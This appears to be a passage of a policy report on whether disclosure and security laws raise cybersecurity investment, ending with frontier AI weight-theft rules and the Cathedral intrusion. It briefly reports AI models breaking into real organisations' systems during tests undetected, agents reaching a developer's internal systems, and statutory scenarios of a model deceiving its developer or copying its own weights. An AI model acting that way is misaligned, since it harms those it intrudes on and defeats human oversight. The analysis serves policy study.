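| Duty, and the first 30 hospitals slip to 3% | 3.0 |

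In the second row, the duty reduces breaches by a fifth, although required spending is only half as effective. In the third row, the careful hospitals start doing only what the rule demands, and about 43% of the gain disappears. Which row is closer to the truth depends on whether a duty changes how the careful hospitals behave. Both rows are consistent with a lower average benefit from required investment.

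The comparison between hospitals may overstate the effect of early investment, because a well-run hospital may both invest early and train its staff well.

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied US hospitals, where the law sets a baseline for security. They distinguish hospitals that adopt security practices in substance from those that adopt them symbolically, and the difference affects how much a hospital benefits from what it buys. This suggests that required spending can lose its value when adoption is symbolic. An inspector can easily confirm that a hospital owns monitoring software, but would have to look much harder to find out whether staff read the alerts.

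### US firms under the GDPR

The GDPR requires companies to report breaches and protect personal data, and backs both duties with large fines. It covers companies outside Europe that handle Europeans' data, so some US firms had to comply while others did not. Motoki and Pinto (2025), in *Regulating data*, compared the two groups before and after enforcement began in May 2018. The firms that had to comply increased their investment more than the others and became less likely to report a breach. Motoki and Pinto estimate that this kept up to 34 million records a year from leaking and saved firms between $205 million and $561 million a year in breach costs.

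The increase in investment may not have been in security. Motoki and Pinto's abstract mentions only investment, whereas according to the University of East Anglia's press release, the firms put more money into data protection. A firm could also have increased its investment without spending more on security, for example by rebuilding its customer database to record consent.

Fewer reported breaches could mean better security, but there are other explanations. For example, a firm that faces a European fine has more reason to keep a breach quiet or to avoid discovering it. Investors may have added to that pressure. According to the press release, exposed firms that were breached after May 2018 lost up to 5.3% more of their share price than other firms, though the estimate is based on only 62 breaches. Heavier penalties encourage both prevention and concealment, and both reduce the number of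 reported breaches.

The GDPR also limits what data firms may collect and keep. A firm that deletes old customer files has fewer records to lose and may have fewer reportable breaches, even if its defences are no better. Customers still benefit, but not because the firm invested more in security.

The third possibility is that breaches became more common in the comparison group. According to the press release, this group consisted of health-care, banking and insurance companies because they already worked under strict data protection laws. The exposed firms, which ranged from business services to makers of shipping containers, probably attract different attackers. Suppose that 5% of exposed firms report a breach each year, both before and after the GDPR, while the rate in the comparison group rises from 5% to 6%. The difference-in-differences estimate would be a fall of one percentage point,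 even though the exposed firms had become no safer. Among 1,000 exposed firms, that would look like ten fewer breaches a year, the same reduction as in the press release.

The reduction came mainly from hacking and malware, as it should if security improved. But weaker monitoring could produce the same pattern, because a firm that monitors its systems less will miss more hacks but will still almost always notice a stolen laptop. Breaches that outsiders discovered would be a better test of whether security improved.

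If the fall in breaches is real, it is strong evidence that a law with duties and fines can reduce them, though we could learn little from it about disclosure alone. Investors expected the GDPR as a whole to be expensive. Exposed firms lost 0.7% to 1.1% of their market value in the week it became enforceable, or between $42 billion and $76 billion by the press release's figures. Even if firms saved $561 million a year forever, that would be worth only about $5.6 billion today at a 10% discount rate. Part of the loss reflects slower sales growth, and the comparison leaves out the benefit to customers, who bear the external harm that the law was meant to reduce. Still, the comparison suggests that few of these firms would have done as much without a legal duty.

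### Security budgets under NIS2

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, surveys organisations in the sectors that NIS2 treats as highly critical, such as energy, banking and health. The latest survey, *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), has responses from 1,080 professionals, 83% of them at large enterprises. It defines security spending broadly, including equipment, software, staff and outsourcing.

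| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median security spending | €0.7 million | €1.4 million | €1.5 million |
| Median share of IT spending | 7.1% | 9% | 9% |

The large increase came in 2023, after the EU had adopted NIS2 but before governments had to put it into national law in October 2024. Organisations may have been preparing for it, but the survey's respondents also changed from year to year. ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*, which reported the 2023 figures, used data from 1,350 organisations, including some in sectors that NIS2 would cover for the first time. If these had larger budgets than earlier respondents, the median would have risen without any organisation spending more. The rise in security's share of IT spending is harder to explain this way, though a change in the mix of sectors could also affect it.

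In the latest survey, 70% of respondents named compliance with regulation as a driver of their security investment. It was the most common answer, and Philippou and colleagues call it the main driver. However, the percentages add up to about 249%, so respondents evidently chose two or three answers each, and some of the 70% may have considered another reason more important. People who deal with regulation every day are also likely to credit it with spending that an attack or a supplier's price rise would have caused anyway.

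The survey also cannot show which part of the regulation mattered. Its question grouped NIS2 with DORA, which covers the digital resilience of financial firms, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital components. All three combine security requirements with reporting duties, so every respondent was moving towards the bottom right corner of the four groups above. The survey has no comparison group outside the regulated sectors, and no group that had to report incidents without also meeting security requirements.

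The difficulties organisations had with NIS2 suggest that its security requirements had a large effect on spending. Half named handling software flaws and patches as one of the hardest parts of NIS2, and 49% named business continuity and disaster recovery. Only about a fifth named detecting threats and handling incidents, the requirement closest to reporting. This is weak evidence, because a requirement can be easy to meet and still affect spending.

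The money has not obviously fixed basic weaknesses. About 28% of organisations took more than three months to patch critical flaws in critical systems, and 30% had not tested or assessed their security in the past year, including 63% of small and medium-sized enterprises. At least 60% of respondents took over a month to install critical patches, compared with 56% in ENISA's 2022 survey. Differences between the samples could explain the change, but there is no sign of a large improvement.

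A shortage of security workers may be part of the reason. Security staff made up 10.6% of IT staff, the lowest share since the surveys began tracking it, and 76% of organisations had trouble attracting security professionals. When many firms must hire from the same small pool, some of the extra spending goes into higher salaries. Organisations have also moved money towards technology and outside providers, but 45% of companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to install critical patches.

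Differences between countries could help separate the effect of the reporting duty from that of the security requirements. Cyprus requires early warnings within six hours. If organisations there bought more monitoring tools than similar organisations in countries with the same security requirements but longer deadlines, the shorter deadline would be a plausible cause. Comparing countries that implemented NIS2 on time with late ones such as Ireland and Spain would be less useful, because the security and reporting duties usually take effect together.

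### Confidential reports to a regulator

CIRCIA's incident reports will go to the US government, not to customers. Its duties are not yet in force, so their effect on security spending cannot be measured. Some firms may have bought detection tools since Congress passed the Act in 2022 to prepare for the 72-hour reporting deadline. But they also faced more ransomware, new demands from insurers and, if listed, the SEC's rule, so a rise in their budgets since then would not show how much CIRCIA contributed.

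The private reports in the American spam experiment are the closest thing to a controlled test, and they had no effect. But they are a poor match for CIRCIA. In the experiment, university researchers told organisations about a problem and could do nothing if they were ignored. Under a reporting law, the firm has to investigate the incident itself and explain it to an authority, which may ask questions or follow up later. The experiment does suggest that information alone is not enough, even when it includes the addresses of the infected machines.

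Kesari found that identity theft fell more under state laws that require reports to an attorney general than under notification laws in general, which is some indirect support for reporting to regulators. But firms usually send those reports alongside letters to customers, some states publish the reports, and an attorney general can sue. The result is therefore better evidence about enforcement than about confidential reporting, and identity theft is not a measure of security spending.

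Confidential reports could also help firms by warning them about attacks on others, but only if the lessons reach them. In ENISA's survey, 81% of organisations took part in information sharing, but in four sectors new to the EU's rules, including public administration and waste water, at least half took part in none. Organisations that don't share information would learn little from each other's reports unless the authority passed on the lessons.

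CIRCIA may eventually allow a much better test. If the final rule covers only firms above a certain size, researchers could compare firms just above the threshold with those just below it, which should be similar in most other ways. Because the incident reports will be confidential, researchers would need another measure, such as security hiring or how quickly firms patch systems that outsiders can see. They should start collecting this data before the duties take effect to establish a baseline.

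## What disclosure-based frontier AI laws say about security

California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish how they protect their most advanced models from theft, and to follow the security practices they publish. Both laws therefore do more than require disclosure. Neither state requires a developer to report a theft unless it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe.

A thief would mainly want the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. State breach notification laws don't cover the theft of weights, because they protect personal data.

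Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law took effect in January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act closely follows SB 53's wording. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

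The California and New York laws apply to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have to publish their security practices. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to do so.

### What developers must publish and report

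SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. Weights presumably count as unreleased if customers can use the model online but cannot download it.

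The law sets no minimum level of protection. Developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but the law does not specify which standards, if any, they must meet.

A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither law requires the developer to send the unredacted text to the state, although New York's regulator may adopt rules on submitting frameworks.

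The New York duties, from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), differ from California's mainly in their deadlines and penalties:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Description of weight security | How the developer "approaches" it | "In detail", how the developer "handles" it |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
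| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |

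Incident reports are confidential. California must produce an anonymized summary of them each year starting in January 2027, and New York must do so from 2028. The public therefore learns much less from these reports than customers learn from a breach letter.

### When a developer must report stolen weights

Both laws require reports of the same four kinds of "critical safety incidents". The first is unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, and the third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

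A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a model will contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
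- carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of a model it sells as an online service. There is no sign that anyone has used the copy. California's law doesn't require the developer to report the theft. The first definition doesn't apply because nobody has died or been hurt. The weights might be worth more than $1 billion, and the law counts intangible property, but a human took them, so no frontier model did any of the three things on the list.

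In New York, a developer must report once it has reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, but there too, a theft without injury doesn't count as one. The 24-hour rule in both states also covers only critical safety incidents, so a stolen model could pose an obvious danger without triggering a report.

The answer could differ if an AI system carried out the theft without human oversight, because the loss might then count as harm from a catastrophic risk. Lawyers could still dispute whether a developer that has kept the original weights has lost any property. If the model deceived its developer and copied its own weights, the fourth definition could require a report even if nobody was hurt. Both laws more readily require a report when a model escapes than when a foreign spy steals it.

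If the developer learned on 1 June that someone had used the stolen copy in an attack that injured people, New York's deadline would be 4 June and California's 16 June. But the developer may never learn this, because a thief has good reason to hide which model he used, and neither law explicitly requires the developer to keep looking for its stolen weights.

Earlier versions of both laws treated theft differently. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 made any unauthorised access to weights reportable, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The original RAISE Act covered compromised weights if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* also lists unauthorised access to weights among the act's examples of a safety incident.

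| Version | Report due after the theft on 1 March |
|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | 16 March |
| SB 53 as enacted | None, unless the theft leads to injury or another listed harm |
| RAISE Act, original version | 4 March, if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act as amended | None, unless the theft leads to injury or another listed harm |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published a second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), in September, after the bill had changed. It lists the limit to incidents that "actually result in harm" among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, so the gap is deliberate.

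An employee might still tell the state about a theft. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. New York's final act has no such protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The SEC's 2023 rule would also require a listed developer, but not a private one, to tell investors about a material theft.

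### How a published practice becomes a duty

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. The amended RAISE Act uses the same words. If a developer's published framework requires two employees to approve every copy of the model weights, and a manager approves one alone, the attorney general can sue even if nobody steals anything.

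This makes the laws hard to classify. Neither sets a security duty in the usual sense, since no legislator or regulator decided how well developers must protect their weights. But each developer is bound by its own description of its security. The SEC's Item 106, by contrast, requires a company to describe its security processes accurately but not to keep them in place.

An enforceable promise also gives the developer a reason to promise little. Suppose two developers have identical security, but one publishes the two-person rule and the other publishes that it "controls access in proportion to risk". At each developer, there is a 10% chance a year that a manager breaks the two-person rule. If the attorney general always found out and obtained the maximum penalty, the first developer would expect to pay $100,000 a year. The second would expect to pay nothing, because it is hard to prove that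 a single approval was out of proportion to the risk. The first developer could therefore save $100,000 a year by copying the second one's wording, without changing how secure its weights are.

A developer could also keep its precise rules in an internal manual and publish only general principles in its framework. The developer must comply with the framework, so the manual would probably be binding only if the framework incorporated it. Redacting the rules does less to avoid liability, because a redacted passage presumably remains part of the framework.

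The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies anticipated this problem. In a letter quoted in the Assembly committee's July analysis, they warned that a developer should not "become beholden to use specific mitigation techniques" when a better one was available. Their concern was reasonable for security, which has to change as attackers do. The enacted law partly addresses it by letting developers change their frameworks at any time, provided they publish and justify any material change within 30 days. However, this also lets a developer weaken a promise without anyone's approval.

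Both laws still limit how vague a developer can be. A framework that omits weight security would violate either law, and both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer complies, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. New York's requirement for detail gives its attorney general a stronger argument against empty wording than California's has. New York's regulator can also add reporting and publication requirements that promote safety and transparency.

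Earlier drafts would have dealt with vague promises more directly. An early RAISE bill on the New York State Senate's website required enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether a developer had followed its protocol. California's July draft required "specific detail", and the committee proposed annual outside audits from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the developer followed its protocol and identified any part too unclear to check. Legislators dropped the audits and the words "specific detail" before SB 53 passed. The law still requires developers to follow their frameworks, but this duty is harder to enforce without those provisions.

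The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue, and New York's higher maximum is less than 0.6%. Neither law specifies how to count violations, so the total could be larger if a court counted each unapproved copy separately.

### The European contrast

The EU's AI Act directly requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

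Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signatories must set a security goal that names the kinds of attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders and outside attackers without state backing, and adopt measures that meet it. They still have some choice over how to protect their model weights, but they cannot simply describe whatever protection they already have, as they can under California's law.

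The code also generally requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. In the example above, a report would be due by 6 March, even if nobody used the copy. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still meet the AI Act's security duty in some other way.

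### Why legislators chose transparency

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to put cybersecurity safeguards in place before training a covered model and to undergo independent audits. Penalties for serious harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for repeat offences.

Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He also argued that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise on a new approach.

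The group's June 2025 report argued that developers know more than anyone else about their models' risks, so policymakers need access to that knowledge. It compared this with the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. Supporters of SB 53 summarised the approach as "trust but verify". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a similar aim of starting with transparency and gathering the evidence needed for later regulation.

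This argument for SB 53's security provisions became much weaker when legislators narrowed the reporting duty. If thieves copied weights from three developers in one year without causing visible harm, California's yearly summary could correctly show no incidents. Legislators considering a real security duty would lack the evidence they most needed. They could read what developers promised in the frameworks, but without audits they would have little independent evidence on whether developers kept those promises. The expert group had emphasised independent evaluation, according to the committee's September analysis.

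Supporters also wanted to stop competition from weakening security. Developers such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary safety commitments, and a press release on the California State Senate's website said the bill would turn these into law and "establish a level playing field". Anthropic, which backed the bill, warned that developers might otherwise cut their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The law puts developers on equal terms only by requiring them all to publish something. It discourages them from quietly abandoning a promise, but it cannot stop a rival from promising less in the first place.

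Hochul gave a different reason for changing New York's law. She wrote that the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments aligned it with California's law and so made compliance simpler for developers covered by both.

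Opponents in California objected most directly to publishing security practices. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies compared it to a bank posting its camera locations and guards' routines online. The expert group had also advised caution about disclosing specific vulnerabilities. This is a good reason to withhold some details, such as which monitoring software a developer uses, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that two people must approve each copy, since a thief would still have to get past both. The July draft already let developers redact sensitive details, and legislators responded to the objection by also requiring less detail. The industry groups still objected to having to justify their redactions.

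The groups also thought a $1 million penalty was too much for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. They argued that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days, although SB 53 lets it amend its report later. They objected that the law exempted smaller companies from its main duties even though such companies could build dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Under this exemption, a company with a highly capable model but revenue below $500 million need not publish anything about how it protects the model's weights.

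### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

Congress could replace both state laws, though the current proposals are drafts with no legal force. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A duty of care might require reasonable protection of model weights, which neither state law does.

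In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so developers still have to comply with them unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

The federal government has also sought voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

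Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in early December to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. If they keep to this schedule, outside audits will begin about three years earlier than they would have under California's abandoned requirement.

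The California audits, however, would have had clearer consequences. A developer would have had to give its auditor access to the relevant documents, and the auditor would have sent a summary to the attorney general. The accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company could miss the deadline without breaking any law. But if a company wrote the audits into its published framework, California could penalise it for not carrying them out.

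## Whether the evidence carries over to frontier AI developers

The evidence on data breaches suggests that California's and New York's frontier AI laws will raise security investment only slightly. Breach notification puts pressure on firms mainly because people whose data leaked may leave or sue, and lenders take that risk into account, but a stolen AI model need not expose anyone's personal data. Disclosure could still affect the leading developers more than it affected a typical American firm, because they are few, rich and closely watched, and the states can penalise them for breaking the promises they publish.

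### Who a theft would hurt

When a thief copies an AI model's weights, people who use the model online lose nothing directly, so they don't need to freeze their credit and have little reason to switch to another model. If criminals use the copy to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients are harmed. They may never have dealt with the developer, and they probably won't learn which model the criminals used, so they can't take their business elsewhere or easily sue.

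Business customers may react more strongly. A law firm that sends confidential documents to a developer could conclude from a theft of model weights that its documents are not safe either. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists "damage to enterprise trust" among the ways AI incidents could hurt Anthropic's investors, along with legal liability and higher security costs. The analyst was discussing AI systems that misbehave, but a theft could damage trust too.

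The developer also has a reason to guard its weights even if the public would never hear of a theft, because a competitor or foreign government that runs a stolen copy catches up at once. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was valued at $965 billion when it filed to sell shares in June 2026. Much of that value depends on having models that others cannot copy. Lenard and Rubin's argument that firms already have strong reasons to protect data therefore applies better to model weights than to customer records.

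Even a strong incentive to invest in security can be far too weak if most of the harm from a breach falls on others. The usual assumption that a firm ignores such harm may not fully apply to Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". This allows managers to spend more on security than would be best for shareholders, but it doesn't show that they do.

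### Whether anyone would learn of it

Both state laws normally require a report only after the developer has noticed the theft, learned that someone was hurt and connected the injury to the stolen copy, all of which a skilled thief would try to prevent.

A developer can miss serious incidents even when nobody is trying to steal anything, as Anthropic did in 2026. Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations in three incidents during tests of the models' hacking ability. The earliest "went undetected for roughly three months", according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed its test records in July. They are weak evidence about how well Anthropic guards its model weights, because Anthropic says the tests ran without its usual monitoring and on machines with no access to its sensitive internal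 systems.

Weights are also harder to remove unnoticed than a customer list, because the files are much larger. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. If the limit were ten megabits a second, copying one terabyte would take more than nine days, which would give the company time to notice. An insider could avoid the limit by carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

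In a hypothetical example that combines these points with Gordon and Loeb's model, a theft costs a developer $2 billion in lost advantage and everyone else $50 billion. Having to report it would cost the developer another $200 million in investigations, legal fees and lost contracts. The developer detects half of all thefts, and in a tenth of the cases it detects, it also learns that the stolen copy hurt someone. When the budget is large, the best level of security spending grows roughly with the square root of the loss.

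| What the law requires | Expected addition to the developer's loss from a theft | Increase in its best security spending |
|---|---|---|
| A report only if the developer links the theft to an injury | $10 million | 0.25% |
| A report of every theft that the developer detects | $100 million | 2.5% |
| Payment for all the harm to others | $50 billion | about 410% |

The increase in the second row is small but could still be well worthwhile. If the developer's spending leaves a 5% annual chance of a theft, the model implies a security budget of about $100 million. Another $2.5 million would lower that chance by about 0.12 percentage points and prevent about $60 million in expected harm each year. These figures are only a rough guide because Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model.

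The example also assumes that a confidential report would cost the developer $200 million. Customers and investors would not react to the report unless it leaked, so the cost would have to come from officials investigating the developer or no longer buying from it.

### Investors

Most of the best-known American AI developers now have public shareholders. Google and Meta have had them for years, and SpaceX, which has an AI division, listed in 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), in a share sale that Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) describes as the largest ever. OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June and was still seeking to list in late October (Associated Press, *AI companies are barrelling toward huge Wall Street debuts*, 2026).

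The SEC's rule may therefore require a company to disclose a theft when the state laws do not. Losing the weights of its best model would very probably be material to Anthropic, which would then have to announce the theft. Alphabet, Google's parent, earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it could more easily argue that a similar theft was immaterial. The Justice Department can also approve a delay in disclosure. It would be most likely to do so if it suspected a foreign government was responsible, so the public might learn about the most dangerous thefts last.

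Share prices have usually fallen by about 1% after publicised breaches, and there is only weak evidence that they fall at all for large companies. But at Anthropic's June valuation, a 1% fall would be a loss of $9.65 billion. Managers who own many shares would notice that, even if researchers could not distinguish it from ordinary market movements.

Investors who want better security have little direct power at Anthropic. One special share gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Other shareholders can still sell their shares, and their willingness to provide money matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in cash against about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, and expects the company to need more money.

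Loans could also give developers an incentive to invest in security. If Anthropic borrowed $100 billion and better security lowered its interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save $100 million a year. Lenders charged companies more after states passed breach notification laws, but the increase reflected the cost of leaked personal data. It is unknown whether lenders would look as closely at the security of model weights.

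### What developers publish about weight security

Investors, customers and officials can put pressure on the weakest developer only if they can identify it. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included protecting their model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had made public about keeping its commitments. The average score was 52% across all commitments but 17% for weight security, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

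A company scored zero if it had published nothing that counted, even if it protected its weights. The other five must have averaged about 54% on weight security (16 × 17 ÷ 5), close to the average for all the commitments. So the low average came mostly from companies that disclosed nothing. A disclosure mandate can fix that problem most easily, but getting companies to disclose something informative is harder.

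Broader indices are weak evidence about weight security. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, gave no developer better than a C+ in either of the two editions of its AI Safety Index published in 2025. But those grades combine many topics, so a company could improve its grade without changing how it guards its weights. An index based on published material also credits a developer only for the protections it describes publicly.

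SB 53 has made some voluntary descriptions binding. Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and said that much of it reflected practices it had followed for years. So the law initially changed little about what Anthropic did, but it made those practices harder to abandon quietly. A developer that had published nothing before had more to add, and could make modest promises.

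Readers will struggle to compare these frameworks because each developer uses its own categories and may redact sensitive details. If one company publishes a two-person rule for copying weights and another redacts the same rule, the first will look safer even though their security is identical. There are also only a handful of large frontier developers to compare, whereas researchers in the spam experiments could rank an organisation among many others of similar size in the same industry.

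The small number of large developers also makes the laws hard to study. Both states' laws apply to all of them, which leaves no comparison group. Even if a law covered three developers chosen at random from six, and all three improved more than any of the others, that result would occur by chance one time in twenty.

Nobody has published a before-and-after comparison of developers' security budgets or staff, and a simple one could mislead because the companies are growing so fast. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter of 2026. If its security team also grew by 45%, that would only match revenue growth and would not be evidence that SB 53 had worked.

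### Reasons to expect a stronger response

Murciano-Goroff's finding that larger firms responded most to California's notification law is a poor reason to expect disclosure mandates to increase security investment at frontier AI developers. It is unclear whether larger firms responded more or less than smaller ones, and the comparison is between nursing homes and grocers of different sizes, which have little in common with companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

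Enforceable promises are a better reason, although the penalty for breaking one is small relative to a large developer's revenue. California's maximum is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes, based on Mowshowitz's figure of $16.8 billion for its third-quarter revenue. A public finding that a developer had broken its own security rules could cost it more through lost government contracts or a shareholder lawsuit.

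People who understand AI also read what developers publish. Anthropic filed a registration statement in which about 90 of roughly 300 pages dealt with risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company warned that its safeguards "are incomplete" and might "fail to operate as intended", a warning that applies to nearly any safeguard. Mowshowitz, who published a close reading two days later, thought such filings were mostly boilerplate but that "the parts that count still count". Few companies' cybersecurity statements get this much attention, and attentive readers are more likely to notice if a developer weakens a promise from one year to the next.

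Other developers also pay attention to disclosures. Anthropic began its review of test records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to the letter from members of Congress. The timing strongly suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for the same problem. Some security chiefs in the Berkeley interviews did likewise when they read about breaches elsewhere. The timing also supports Gordon and colleagues' argument that shared information can lead firms to do security work sooner. The members of Congress followed the disclosures too, and they wrote again because they found Anthropic's first answers inadequate.

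The frameworks could also change budgets without any reaction from outsiders. Rules that protect model weights slow down the researchers who use those weights every day. A head of security who wants to limit access can point to a binding public document when a research team asks for an exception. The security chiefs in the Berkeley study used notification laws the same way.

A published rule helps the head of security more if it is precise. The head of security can settle an argument with a research team by citing a promise that two people will approve each copy of the weights, but not by citing a promise to "manage access appropriately."

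### The Cathedral intrusion

On 26 October 2026, the Washington Post reported that a security startup called Cathedral had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. Its researchers ran AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, under a scheme in which Anthropic lets outsiders test its systems and report what they find. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

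Anthropic said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic also said the researchers had first spent days trying to break into the company's own software and given up (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

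凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Post's article, adds that the systems held some business contacts and basic user account records, and that Anthropic informed federal officials. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not fully following the scheme's rules. Cathedral replied that it had minimized its access to data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft at the Post's invitation. He thought the problem was real and widespread, and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

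Cathedral sells security tools and gains from a frightening story, while Anthropic was about to sell shares and gained from a reassuring one. A regulator with access to both companies' records could have settled the dispute. But hardly any disclosure law applied, judging by what both companies have made public:

| Law | Was a report required? |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No. Nobody reached the weights or suffered injury. |
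| New York's RAISE Act | No. It takes effect in January 2027 and defines incidents in much the same way. |
| SEC rule on material incidents | No. Anthropic was not yet a listed company. |
| CIRCIA | No. Its duties are not yet in force. |
| State breach notification laws | Probably not, unless the records included details such as Social Security numbers or passwords. |
| GDPR | Possibly, to a regulator, if the records covered people in Europe and the access put them at risk. |

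Personal data laws were therefore the most likely to apply, although the internal messages about advanced models might be more useful to someone planning to steal a model. Even if Anthropic had already been a listed company, it would have had to report the intrusion to investors only if it considered the intrusion material, and it described the systems involved as a "limited set".

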